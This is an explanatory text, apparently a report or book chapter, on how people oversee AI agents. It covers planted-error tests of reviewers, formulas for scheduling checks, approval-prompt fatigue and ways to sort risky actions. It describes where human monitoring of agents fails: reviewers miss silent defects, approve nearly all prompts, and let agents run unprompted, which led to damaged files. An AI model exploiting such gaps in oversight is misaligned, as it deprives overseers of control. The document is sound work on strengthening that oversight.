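In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the difference must be time spent making the fix. But Kaufman and colleagues also found a difference, though a smaller one, in a task where nobody had to fix anything. Programmers averaged 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. For correct assertions, the times were similar whether programmers judged them rightly or wrongly.

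Even so, the extra time may partly result from finding an error. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud. The programmers often suspected that something was wrong and then worked through an example to confirm it. Making every reviewer wait ten minutes would not necessarily prompt that suspicion.

Review times are also hard to compare across tasks. Participants spent the least time on the billing task, about 6 minutes on average, and caught its defect most often. They spent almost 9 minutes on the timetable task and nearly always missed the defect. It is therefore best to compare a reviewer's time with the usual time for similar items, preferably the reviewer's own. Approving a document in four seconds when it takes two minutes to read is suspicious whatever the usual time is.

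Participants who fixed a silent defect also paused more, spending 62% of the task without typing, against 43% for those who missed it. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups. Dissanayake and colleagues think people may have been reading or reasoning during the pauses, which is plausible, but an activity log can't show whether someone is thinking or has left the desk. The measure is also of little use when the reviewer only has to click "approve".

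The thoroughness rating was a better measure of checking than the confidence rating, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. But when someone rated their thoroughness on a task above their own average, they had usually spent longer on it and run the code more often. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed, and only one of them rated it lower. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

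Sensors added little. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across the whole group, people who fixed defects shifted their gaze less often than those who didn't. When Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's successes with their failures, most of the gaze differences disappeared and one reversed. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from failures.

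A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups contained 12 and 6 people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The two groups add up to 13 fixes in 35 cases, but the paper gives 40% for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14. A single case matters in a group as small as the second. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just caught an obvious mistake may return to their usual level of care after one correct result, and a reliable agent produces long runs of correct results.

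### Running a planted-error test

An organisation can measure effective oversight as these researchers did, by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. For example, if a company's agent books business trips and clerks review the bookings before payment, the company could plant a fare that excludes the suitcase an employee asked for, a return flight on the wrong day, or a hotel on the wrong side of the city.

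The best source of planted errors is the agent's own past mistakes, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that ordinary models immediately reached the top of the scale. Making the errors harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated a key measure. For a booking, the equivalent is a summary that does not mention luggage.

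Someone other than the person who planted the errors should then confirm that they are real errors and that a clerk could find them with the information available. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in experimental designs, has a useful procedure for this. Human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. They learn what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judge whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid.

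The planted errors must also be harmless. The booking system should mark every test item and block payment for it, whatever the clerk decides. If a clerk misses an error planted in a real employee's trip, the employee must still get the right flight. Using copies of old requests is safer than altering live ones.

The test also needs bookings that are known to be correct. Without them, a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers in which different models caught 31 to 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 correct changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most correct work.

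A rejection should count as a catch only if the clerk gives the right reason. A clerk who sends back a booking because the hotel looks expensive has not found the missing suitcase. In the astrophysics test, 44 of one reviewer's 46 rejections of defective code were for the planted defect. Ma and colleagues also planted errors in a plan and a data analysis for people to review without AI. They credited a catch only when they could tie it to words the person had written. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, describes a stricter rule for AI judges. The judge sees each step with and without the planted error, and is credited with a catch only if it flags the faulty version and accepts the other. In tests with people, the two versions should go to different reviewers, because anyone who saw both could spot the change.

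For each booking, the company should record the clerk's decision, the reason for it, the time it took, and how sure the clerk is that it is right, as a percentage. A percentage is better than a five-point scale because it can be compared directly with how often the clerk was right. Clerks can fill in NASA-TLX and rate their thoroughness after each block of bookings, rather than only at the end.

Comparing the early and late blocks shows whether checking deteriorates. Each planted error should come early for some clerks and late for others, because otherwise a harder set of errors in the second half could look like fatigue. The decline may come sooner than expected. In a small pilot by Kaufman and colleagues, participants began to lose attention after ten assertions, which took about two minutes each.

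The workload scores help explain any decline. If clerks catch fewer errors late in the session while their ratings for mental demand and effort rise, they probably have too much to review. If their effort ratings fall too, they have probably stopped trying, and a shorter session may not be enough to change that.

### Calculating the results

Three figures summarise the test:

- catch rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors reviewed
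- false-alarm rate = correct items rejected ÷ correct items reviewed
- calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of decisions that were right

Suppose a clerk reviews 100 bookings, of which 20 contain a planted error and 80 are correct. The clerk catches 12 of the errors and wrongly rejects 8 of the correct bookings. The catch rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The clerk makes the right decision on 12 + 72 = 84 bookings. If their average confidence is 90%, the calibration gap is six percentage points.

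The overall gap is only six points mainly because most of the bookings were correct and the clerk accepted most of those. On the 20 bookings with errors, the clerk was right 60% of the time. If their average confidence on these was 88%, the gap was 28 points. The overall gap can hide overconfidence like this, so it is worth calculating the gap separately for bookings with and without errors.

The catch rate and false-alarm rate can also be used to estimate what happens in ordinary work. If the agent gets 5% of bookings wrong, 1,000 bookings include 50 errors. If those errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the clerk would catch 30, let 20 through and hold up 95 good bookings. Only about a quarter of the clerk's rejections would be justified, and colleagues might start to ignore them.

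With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate is a rough estimate. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *p* is the observed catch rate and *n* the number of planted errors, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% Wilson interval |
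|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

If the clerk catches 12 of 20 errors, their true catch rate might be below half or above three-quarters. Even a clerk who catches all 20 could miss one error in seven over the long run.

Comparisons within a session are less certain still. Suppose the 12 catches were 8 out of 10 in the first half and 4 out of 10 in the second. Even if the clerk's attention had not changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would turn up about one time in six. The company would need to repeat the test or combine results from several clerks before concluding that long sessions cause the decline.

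The Wilson interval accounts only for chance. Using it assumes that the planted errors are a fair sample of the errors that matter. In the programming experiment, success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. A company that planted six errors like the billing refund would get a very different result from one that planted six like the timetable. Combining results from several clerks causes a similar problem. If some clerks are much better than others, giving ten errors to each of ten clerks provides less information than 100 independent trials. It helps to report the results for each type of error and each clerk alongside the total.

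### How planted errors change behaviour

People check more carefully when they know they may be being tested. One participant in the programming experiment failed a task that had seemed to go well, decided that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked the second round more thoroughly. This may partly explain why participants fixed nearly twice as many silent defects in that round, although they had also had more practice. A clerk who has just learned about a planted error may likewise do better than usual for a while. To measure normal checking, the company should withhold the results until the test is over and leave enough correct bookings between the planted errors.

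Keeping the whole programme secret would also be a mistake, since clerks who discovered it might feel tricked and stop cooperating. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that there will be tests, but not when, and to explain what the results are for. The company can run an announced test for comparison. If clerks catch 90% of errors when they know about the test and 60% when they don't, they can find the errors but usually aren't looking hard enough. If they catch 60% both times, they more likely lack knowledge or information, and telling them to pay attention will not help.

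Planting many errors also makes errors more common than usual, which gives people more reason to look for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a related effect in an AI reviewer that checked figures in drafts. When the experimenters told it to expect errors in 3% of drafts, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, where nine were enough to check every line. The instructions told the reviewer how much each lookup and each missed error would count against it, so its behaviour is weak evidence about people. But Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees also described checking less once the AI had proved reliable.

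A more realistic test takes longer because it plants fewer errors per booking. If the company plants five errors in every 100 bookings, it needs 400 bookings to plant 20 errors and 2,000 to plant 100. A small travel desk might take months to handle that many. It could run a shorter test with a higher error rate, as long as it treats the result as an upper estimate of how well its clerks normally check.

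Clerks may also learn to look for the kinds of error that are planted. If every test involves luggage, they will check the luggage allowance first and may check little else. The planted errors should therefore change regularly and include new kinds of mistake as the agent or its tasks change. Rewarding clerks only for catches would encourage them to reject anything doubtful, so any target for the catch rate also needs a limit on false alarms.

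Clerks may also come to assume that most errors are planted. A clerk who finds a strange payment might then reject it as a test without telling anyone, and the company would lose its warning of a real fault. Clerks should therefore report every error in the same way, and the company should tell them soon after each test which errors it planted.

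## Choosing when in a task to ask for a check

A test with planted errors measures how well people review what the agent shows them, but a review's value also depends on when it happens. In the Lisbon booking, the agent could ask the traveller to approve the plan, confirm every step, confirm at intervals, or confirm only the finished booking.

| When the user checks | Errors the user can see | What checking costs | What the agent must redo if there is an error |
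|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Missing steps and misunderstood goals, such as no step for luggage | One reading of the plan, and the effort of predicting what each step will do | Nothing if the user finds it now; otherwise everything that depended on the faulty step |
| After every step | Wrong details in the latest action, such as the wrong return date | One check per step, with the agent waiting each time | One step |
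| At intervals | Problems in the combined result of several steps, such as the chosen flight and fare | A few checks, each covering part of the trace | The steps since the error, up to one interval |
| At the end | Whatever shows in the finished result | One check, then a search through the whole trace if something looks wrong | Everything from the error onwards |

Plan approval is the only check that lets users fix an error without wasting any of the agent's work. But it can't reveal mistakes the agent makes later, and users in the experiment by He and colleagues edited some correct plans and made them wrong. Users who confirm every step see each action in detail but may not notice a missing step, because no prompt appears for it.

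Frequent prompts also wear people down. Anthropic writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that asking users of its coding agent to approve each command or file change leads to approval fatigue. The Decoder reports that new users let this agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

Checking only at the end interrupts nobody, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that it shifts the work of verification to setting the agent's limits beforehand, having the system keep evidence during the run, and validating and repairing the result afterward. The paper also warns that a short final summary can hide when the decisive action occurred. A confirmation that reads "Manchester to Lisbon, £143" doesn't show that the agent passed over a fare that included a suitcase.

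### How people look for an error in a finished run

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to work out where checks should go between these extremes. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks: planning travel, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image, and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of their first task and only the final result of the other four.

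Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One participant found checking every step no better, saying "I'd rather do it myself". One of the agents let users take control whenever they liked, but six participants said this kind of control still left them unsure when to look.

When something had gone wrong, people usually went through the same four stages:

1. Confirmation: they compared the final screenshot with what they expected.
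2. Diagnosis: they skimmed the whole history, then went through it from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
3. Correction: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent worked forward again from there.

Diagnosing an error often meant comparing the agent's words with its screenshots. In one travel task, the list of actions included a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so someone who read only the list would have found nothing wrong.

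Most runs followed this pattern. All 40 runs (five tasks for each of eight people) included confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five runs, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as an error, since a slightly more expensive hotel might have better transport. In the other three, all from the game, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the original mistake. They had overlooked it because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

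### The decision model

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses the checks so as to minimise the expected time to a correct result. It needs these inputs for a task of *N* steps:

- *p*<sub>m</sub>: the probability that the agent does step *m* correctly, given that everything before it is correct
- *t*<sub>confirm</sub>: the time a user takes to judge whether the work so far is correct
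- *t*<sub>diagnose</sub>: the time to inspect one step while looking for an error
- *t*<sub>correct</sub>: the time to tell the agent what to change
- *t*<sub>redo</sub>: the time the agent takes to repeat one step

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

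*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*<sub>confirm</sub> + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *t*<sub>correct</sub> + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *P* is the probability that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are correct, which is the product of their *p* values
- *F*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one, which is (1 − *p*<sub>m</sub>) times the *p* values of the steps between *i* and *m*
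- *D*(*m*) is the time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m*
- *R*(*m*) is the time for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*
- *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks *j*, with *V*(*N*) = 0

The first term is the time the check takes. The second covers the case in which the work is correct and the agent continues. The third covers every place where the first error might be, and includes the time to find the error, explain it, redo the work and finish the task. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps because that takes the same time wherever the checks are.

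The objective is to minimize *V*(0), the expected time from the start. An algorithm works backwards from the last step, where there is always a check, and stores the best next check for each starting point. Correction time doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to explain every error no matter when it turns up.

The model lets each step have its own reliability and timings. In one simulation of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues made four middle steps less reliable, each with a 75% chance of success, and the best schedule had more checks there. When they made later confirmations slower, the checks in the best schedule were further apart towards the end.

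All of this depends on the strong assumption that users who check the work always judge correctly whether it is right so far and, if it is wrong, always find the first faulty step. The five unidentified errors in the formative study contradict this assumption. After a successful check, the model treats every earlier step as correct and excludes it from later checks. It also assumes that the task has clear right and wrong answers, that users don't know the task well enough to skip parts of the trace, and that one error spoils the steps after it.

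### What the experiment with 48 people found

To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same place. Each person also did one run without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

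The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model assumed that the agent got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time. If participants found an error during a check, they marked the first wrong step and the agent redid everything from there.

Intermediate checks reduced average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for Overcooked. It depended heavily on when in the task the error occurred, at about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle. When the error came late, tasks took 4.5% longer with intermediate checks, because the user had already stopped for checks that found nothing.

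Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. Participants spent more time on confirmation overall, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because there was less history to consider. Some people particularly disliked searching a complete trace without knowing where to start, although diagnosis took only 9% of the time.

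An organisation would probably save less time than reported. The main comparison covers 144 pairs of runs, the same as the number of pairs with an error. Based on the model's reliability figures, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those the intermediate checks would only add time.

The agent's execution also accounted for 78% of the measured time, and much of the saving came from having less to redo. Participants may not have waited through all of that execution, since seven runs of about four minutes each would take nearly half an hour and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

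The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so it can't show whether this schedule beats approving the plan or confirming every step. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules with randomly placed checks, from about one check in total to one per step. Schedules with very few or very many checks took longer, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the model, including perfect detection. The results from the 48 participants cover time and preference, not how many errors they caught.

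### A formula for the interval

When every step is about equally reliable, a much simpler calculation gives a reasonable interval. It comes from computing, where long calculations periodically save their state so that a crash doesn't destroy all the work. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, trace the standard rule to Young. The best period between saves is roughly √(2*C*μ), where *C* is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between errors. On average, an error strikes halfway through a period and wastes the work done since the last save.

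The same reasoning works for an agent. Let *c* be the cost of one check, measured in the time the agent takes for one step, *q* the probability of an error at each step, and *k* the number of steps between checks. The extra time per step is then about

*c*/*k* + *qk*/2

The first part is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of redoing work. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

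*k* = √(2*c*/*q*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check takes half as long as a step (*c* = 0.5) and the agent makes an error once in 100 steps (*q* = 0.01). The best interval between checks is then 10 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Redoing, per step | Total extra time, in step-times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
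| 20 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

If the agent makes an error only once in 400 steps (*q* = 0.0025), the best interval is 20 steps. An agent that is four times as reliable therefore needs half as many checks, not a quarter as many. The interval doesn't need to be exact. In the first example, checking every 5 or every 20 steps is only a quarter worse than checking every 10, so an organisation can move a check to a convenient point in the task.

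The formula assumes that errors are rare, that the next check finds every error, and that the agent must redo every step from the error onwards. The first assumption fails for an unreliable agent. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which a check took as long as a step. When steps were 99% reliable, the best schedule was a single check at the end, which fits the formula's interval of 14 steps between checks. At 70% reliability or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step, while the formula gives an interval of two or three steps.

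### What happens when checks miss errors

The assumption of perfect detection matters more. Suppose a reviewer catches only 40% of errors, about the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the programming experiment. With a check every 10 steps and an error in 1% of steps, about one interval in ten contains an error. To catch one error, a perfect reviewer needs 10 checks, which take 5 step-times, while a reviewer who catches 40% needs 25 checks, or 12.5 step-times.

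A pass from a reviewer who catches only 40% of errors is also weaker evidence that the work is correct. Before the check, there is roughly a 10% chance that the last 10 steps contain an error. A pass from a perfect reviewer would reduce that to zero, but a pass from the 40% reviewer reduces it only to about 6%. If nobody looks at those steps again, a 100-step task that passes all ten of this reviewer's checks still has about a 45% chance of containing an error.

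How the interval should change depends on whether the reviewer can catch a missed error at a later check. If each check has an independent 40% chance of revealing an old error, the reviewer misses an error 1.5 times on average before finding it. The agent then has to redo about 2*k* steps per error instead of *k*/2. The extra time becomes *c*/*k* + 2*qk*, and the best interval in the example falls from 10 steps to 5.

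But if missed errors are never checked again, as in Zhou and colleagues' model, the same catch rate has the opposite effect. The agent redoes work only for the 40% of errors that the reviewer finds, so the extra time is *c*/*k* + 0.4*qk*/2 and the best interval rises to about 16 steps. The total extra time falls from 0.10 to 0.06 step-times per step. By this measure, a reviewer who misses most errors looks more efficient than a perfect one, and a reviewer who catches nothing looks the most efficient.

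Real checks probably fall between these two cases. A wrong date may become obvious once the hotel and flight dates don't match. But a traveller who didn't think about luggage at the first check has no particular reason to think of it at the second.

The perverse result arises because the calculation leaves out the harm from undetected errors. If each undetected error does harm equivalent to *L* step-times, the expected loss adds *q*(1 − *d*)*L* to each step, where *d* is the catch rate. With *L* = 100, the 40% reviewer leaves an expected loss of 0.6 step-times per step, about ten times the time spent on checking and redoing combined. If each error is reviewed only once, changing the interval does not reduce that loss, but a better check does. Suppose that doubling the length of each check raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%. At an interval of 16 steps, this would add about 0.05 step-times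 of checking and redoing per step and reduce the expected loss by 0.2 step-times per step.

Adaptive schedules could have a related problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the agent's estimated reliability after each success or failure. Like a reviewer judging from experience, the system would count missed errors as successes and space the checks too far apart. With a 40% catch rate, it would record 0.4 errors per 100 steps instead of 1, and the formula would again give 16 steps between checks instead of the correct 10.

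Missed errors also make it risky to keep only the latest saved version. Aupy and colleagues show that when a computer detects errors late and has room for only a few saved states, every saved state may already be corrupt, so the calculation has to restart from the beginning. An agent that edits a document or a codebase should keep several earlier versions, because even one that a reviewer approved may contain the error. Restoring an earlier version can't undo some actions, so these need a check beforehand, even when no regular check is due.

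Two schedules of checks can take the same amount of time but differ in cognitive load, because one leaves the user free for most of the run while the other interrupts them repeatedly. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 63% of participants agreed that intermediate checks lowered their cognitive burden, but the experiment didn't measure workload under each schedule. Participants also wanted few checks on tasks they thought of as simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even though the agent often failed at them. A schedule based on actual error rates may therefore feel excessive to users on tasks whose risk they underestimate.

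### What people do between checks

These calculations assume the user is ready whenever the agent stops. In practice, people have to do something while it works. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used agents regularly, most of them several times a day. The waits lasted from 15 seconds to several minutes, and people couldn't predict their length. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

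Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked. For example, one person stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow and felt they were wasting time, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Eleven also switched to other work while waiting, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

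Pu and colleagues then observed 16 people making short videos or simple web tools with an agent. Each person worked once with the normal interface and once with Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own. Sidecar read the agent's trace, listed decisions the agent had made without being told to, and suggested ideas to explore. Users could ask it questions without interrupting the agent.

With the normal interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits. With Sidecar, the waits were about as long, but participants spent 13% of the time on other tabs and left during 7 of 63 waits. They reported less drifting attention (a median of 3 instead of 6 on a seven-point scale) but more mental demand (5 instead of 2.5). The extra effort went partly into thinking about the task and partly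 into interpreting the suggestions and relating them to the agent's work.

Users can keep an agent's page open without following its work. One participant left the tab open while using a phone, and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cautions that window focus, cursor movement and scrolling do not prove attention. Sidecar users felt more involved, but their ratings for understanding what the agent was doing rose only from 4.5 to 5, which was not a significant difference, though six described finding unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. The study planted no errors, so it can't show whether Sidecar helped users catch more errors, and the tool's novelty may have helped hold their attention.

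Other people fill the wait by running more agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding sessions at once, most commonly three. Developers started extra sessions because they had downtime, but the extra sessions used it up. One said that with five or six running, they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". The signals developers most reliably missed were errors and requests for clarification, which needed a quick response. A session might wait for an answer until someone happened to look at it.

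A scheduled check therefore doesn't guarantee a prompt review. If the agent stops after 10 steps and the user returns five minutes later, the delay may waste more time than the check was meant to save. If the agent carries on without an answer, the interval between reviews is longer than planned.

### What it costs to come back

The resumption lag is the time a person needs to pick up a task again after an interruption. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes research at Cardiff University in which people did a seven-step task on a computer. After an interruption of only five seconds, they took longer than normal on the next step because they had to work out where they were and what they had meant to do.

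Complex work can take much longer to resume. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* reports that across 10,000 sessions, 86 programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after returning to work. When interrupted in the middle of an edit, they resumed within a minute only 10% of the time. These figures describe people returning to their own programming, so they are more relevant to the work that an approval prompt interrupts. They don't show how long it takes to answer the prompt.

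A user who has left a run has to pick up a task twice, first the agent's and then their own. While away, they may also keep wondering whether the agent needs them. Pu and colleagues describe this as monitoring two tasks at once, unlike the usual account of interruption, in which people leave one task for another and then return. One of their participants said, "your vigilance is everywhere". In Long and colleagues' survey of 16 developers before a later experiment, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing and 15 had difficulty reconstructing an agent's decisions.

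The interval formula can include this cost. Suppose a check has a fixed cost *a*, for switching tasks and recalling the goal, and a reading cost *b* for each step since the last check. The extra time per step is

(*a* + *bk*)/*k* + *qk*/2 = *a*/*k* + *b* + *qk*/2

Reading time doesn't affect the best interval between checks, because a careful user has to read every step sooner or later. Of the user's time, only the fixed amount each check takes, *a*, affects the interval, which is *k* = √(2*a*/*q*). With 20-second steps and *q* = 0.01, the best interval is 10 steps if the user is already watching and the fixed time is half a step. If the user has been doing something else and needs an extra minute, the fixed time rises to 3.5 steps and the best interval to about 26.

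That answer is again based only on time. A longer gap gives the returning user more to read with less context, which could lower the catch rate, though none of these experiments measured it. DX's *The cost of interrupted work* summarizes an experiment in which people worked faster to compensate for interruptions but reported more stress, frustration, effort and time pressure. A quick reply to an approval prompt may therefore be a sign of strain.

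Interruptions tend to be less disruptive at a natural break, and the interval formula leaves plenty of flexibility to schedule checks there. In the flight booking, a good moment for a check is after the agent has chosen a flight and fare but before it enters the traveller's details. The traveller then has one complete decision to judge, and the agent has little to redo if the fare is wrong. If the agent is fairly reliable and the run lasts only a minute or so, no other check may be needed between the plan and the payment.

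## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Some actions, such as payments, need a person's approval every time. Choosing these actions is the hard part, because people who have to approve everything tend to stop reading what they approve.

### How an approval prompt works

An agent acts by issuing tool calls, such as a command to run, a file to change or a button to click. The software that runs the agent receives each call first and can hold it while it checks its permission rules. Under each rule, the software allows the call, refuses it, or asks the user. If it asks, the user sees a prompt and can usually allow the action once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. In a coding agent, the held action is often a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. In a browser agent, it might be the click that submits a payment form.

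Many prompts show very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production agents consist of a raw command on a single line, and some agents just ask "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some cases involved both.)

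### What a 93% approval rate means

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's 2026 account of building an automatic approval mode for it. Anthropic cites this as a reason to let an AI model approve most actions instead. It does not say how many prompts it counted, over what period, or whether users approved deletions as readily as harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

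Neither figure shows how well people checked. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, 5 of them for harmful actions, and the user approves 930. The 70 refusals could include all 5 harmful actions or none.

| | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Total approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 5 | 65 | 930 | 100% |
| Worst case | 0 | 70 | 930 | 0% |

If five of 1,000 approval prompts were for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Good reviewers of a mostly safe agent should therefore have a high approval rate, and an organisation that pressed them to refuse more might only get more refusals of safe actions. To learn what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch, the organisation would have to plant some harmful actions or investigate what the approved ones did.

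Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of single prompts, so they don't approve everything they see. The gap doesn't prove inattention, since users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a single command gives them less to disagree with.

### Fatigue or sensible reliance

People might approve quickly because of approval fatigue, or because they have learned that nearly every prompt is harmless and decided that reading each one isn't worth the time. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, and a person who spends 10 seconds reading each prompt catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, then reading saves time overall only if a harmful action would take more than about 37 minutes to fix. Most edits to a file with a backup would take less time than that to undo.

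Fatigue and sensible reliance on the agent both predict fast approvals and a high approval rate. To tell them apart, a study could place the same dangerous action at random points in people's sessions. If people caught it less often later in a session, that alone would not show fatigue, because they also learn over time how reliable the agent is. The study could therefore include a rest break, which should restore attention without changing what people believe about the agent. It could also tell people the agent's true error rate at the start and vary the stakes. People who rely on the agent sensibly should check more when a mistake would be more serious, even late in a session.

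The closest thing to such a study is an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but the testers may also have learned that the prompts were safe, and Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time.

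The 17% matters just as much, because it means that most testers missed the command before they had much chance to tire. They were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing manual approval.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 real reviews of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. But they may have learned which of the agents' changes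 were safe. Counting the defects that later surfaced in approved changes would help test this. If experienced reviewers let more defects through from equally good code, declining attention would be the better explanation.

Users describe a mixture of the two. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is consistent with sensible reliance. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

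A tired person may also have good reason to skim approval prompts when nearly all of them are harmless. If 995 of 1,000 prompts are harmless and the other five look the same, that person will probably skim the harmful ones too. Urging them to concentrate would not help much, but removing most of the harmless prompts might.

### What earlier software warnings showed

Phones and browsers had this problem long before agents did. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app listed at installation. But Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, and that well-designed warnings can work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite both studies and argue that agents add a new difficulty, because the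 information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

An Android app listed its permissions whether or not anything was wrong, whereas a browser warns people about a particular suspected danger. A prompt for every routine command is more like the Android list. If an agent asked only before consequential actions, its prompts would be more like the browser warning, though most would still appear when nothing was wrong.

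### Sorting the actions

Whoever sets up an agent can decide in advance which kinds of action deserve a prompt by asking four questions about each:

1. Reach: does the task need this action, and does the action stay within the data, accounts and people the task involves? If not, refuse it, and have the agent request a wider task if it really needs one.
2. Severity: what is the worst plausible result, for the user or anyone else? If it is trivial, let the action run.
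3. Reversibility: could someone undo the action completely, and would they notice the mistake in time? If so, let it run and keep a record. If not, see whether a reversible version would do.
4. Judgement: could this person tell a right action from a wrong one using what the prompt shows? If so, ask. If not, restrict the action or send it to someone who can judge it.

An approval prompt that the user can't evaluate adds to their cognitive load and makes someone look responsible for the action, but it doesn't make the action safer.

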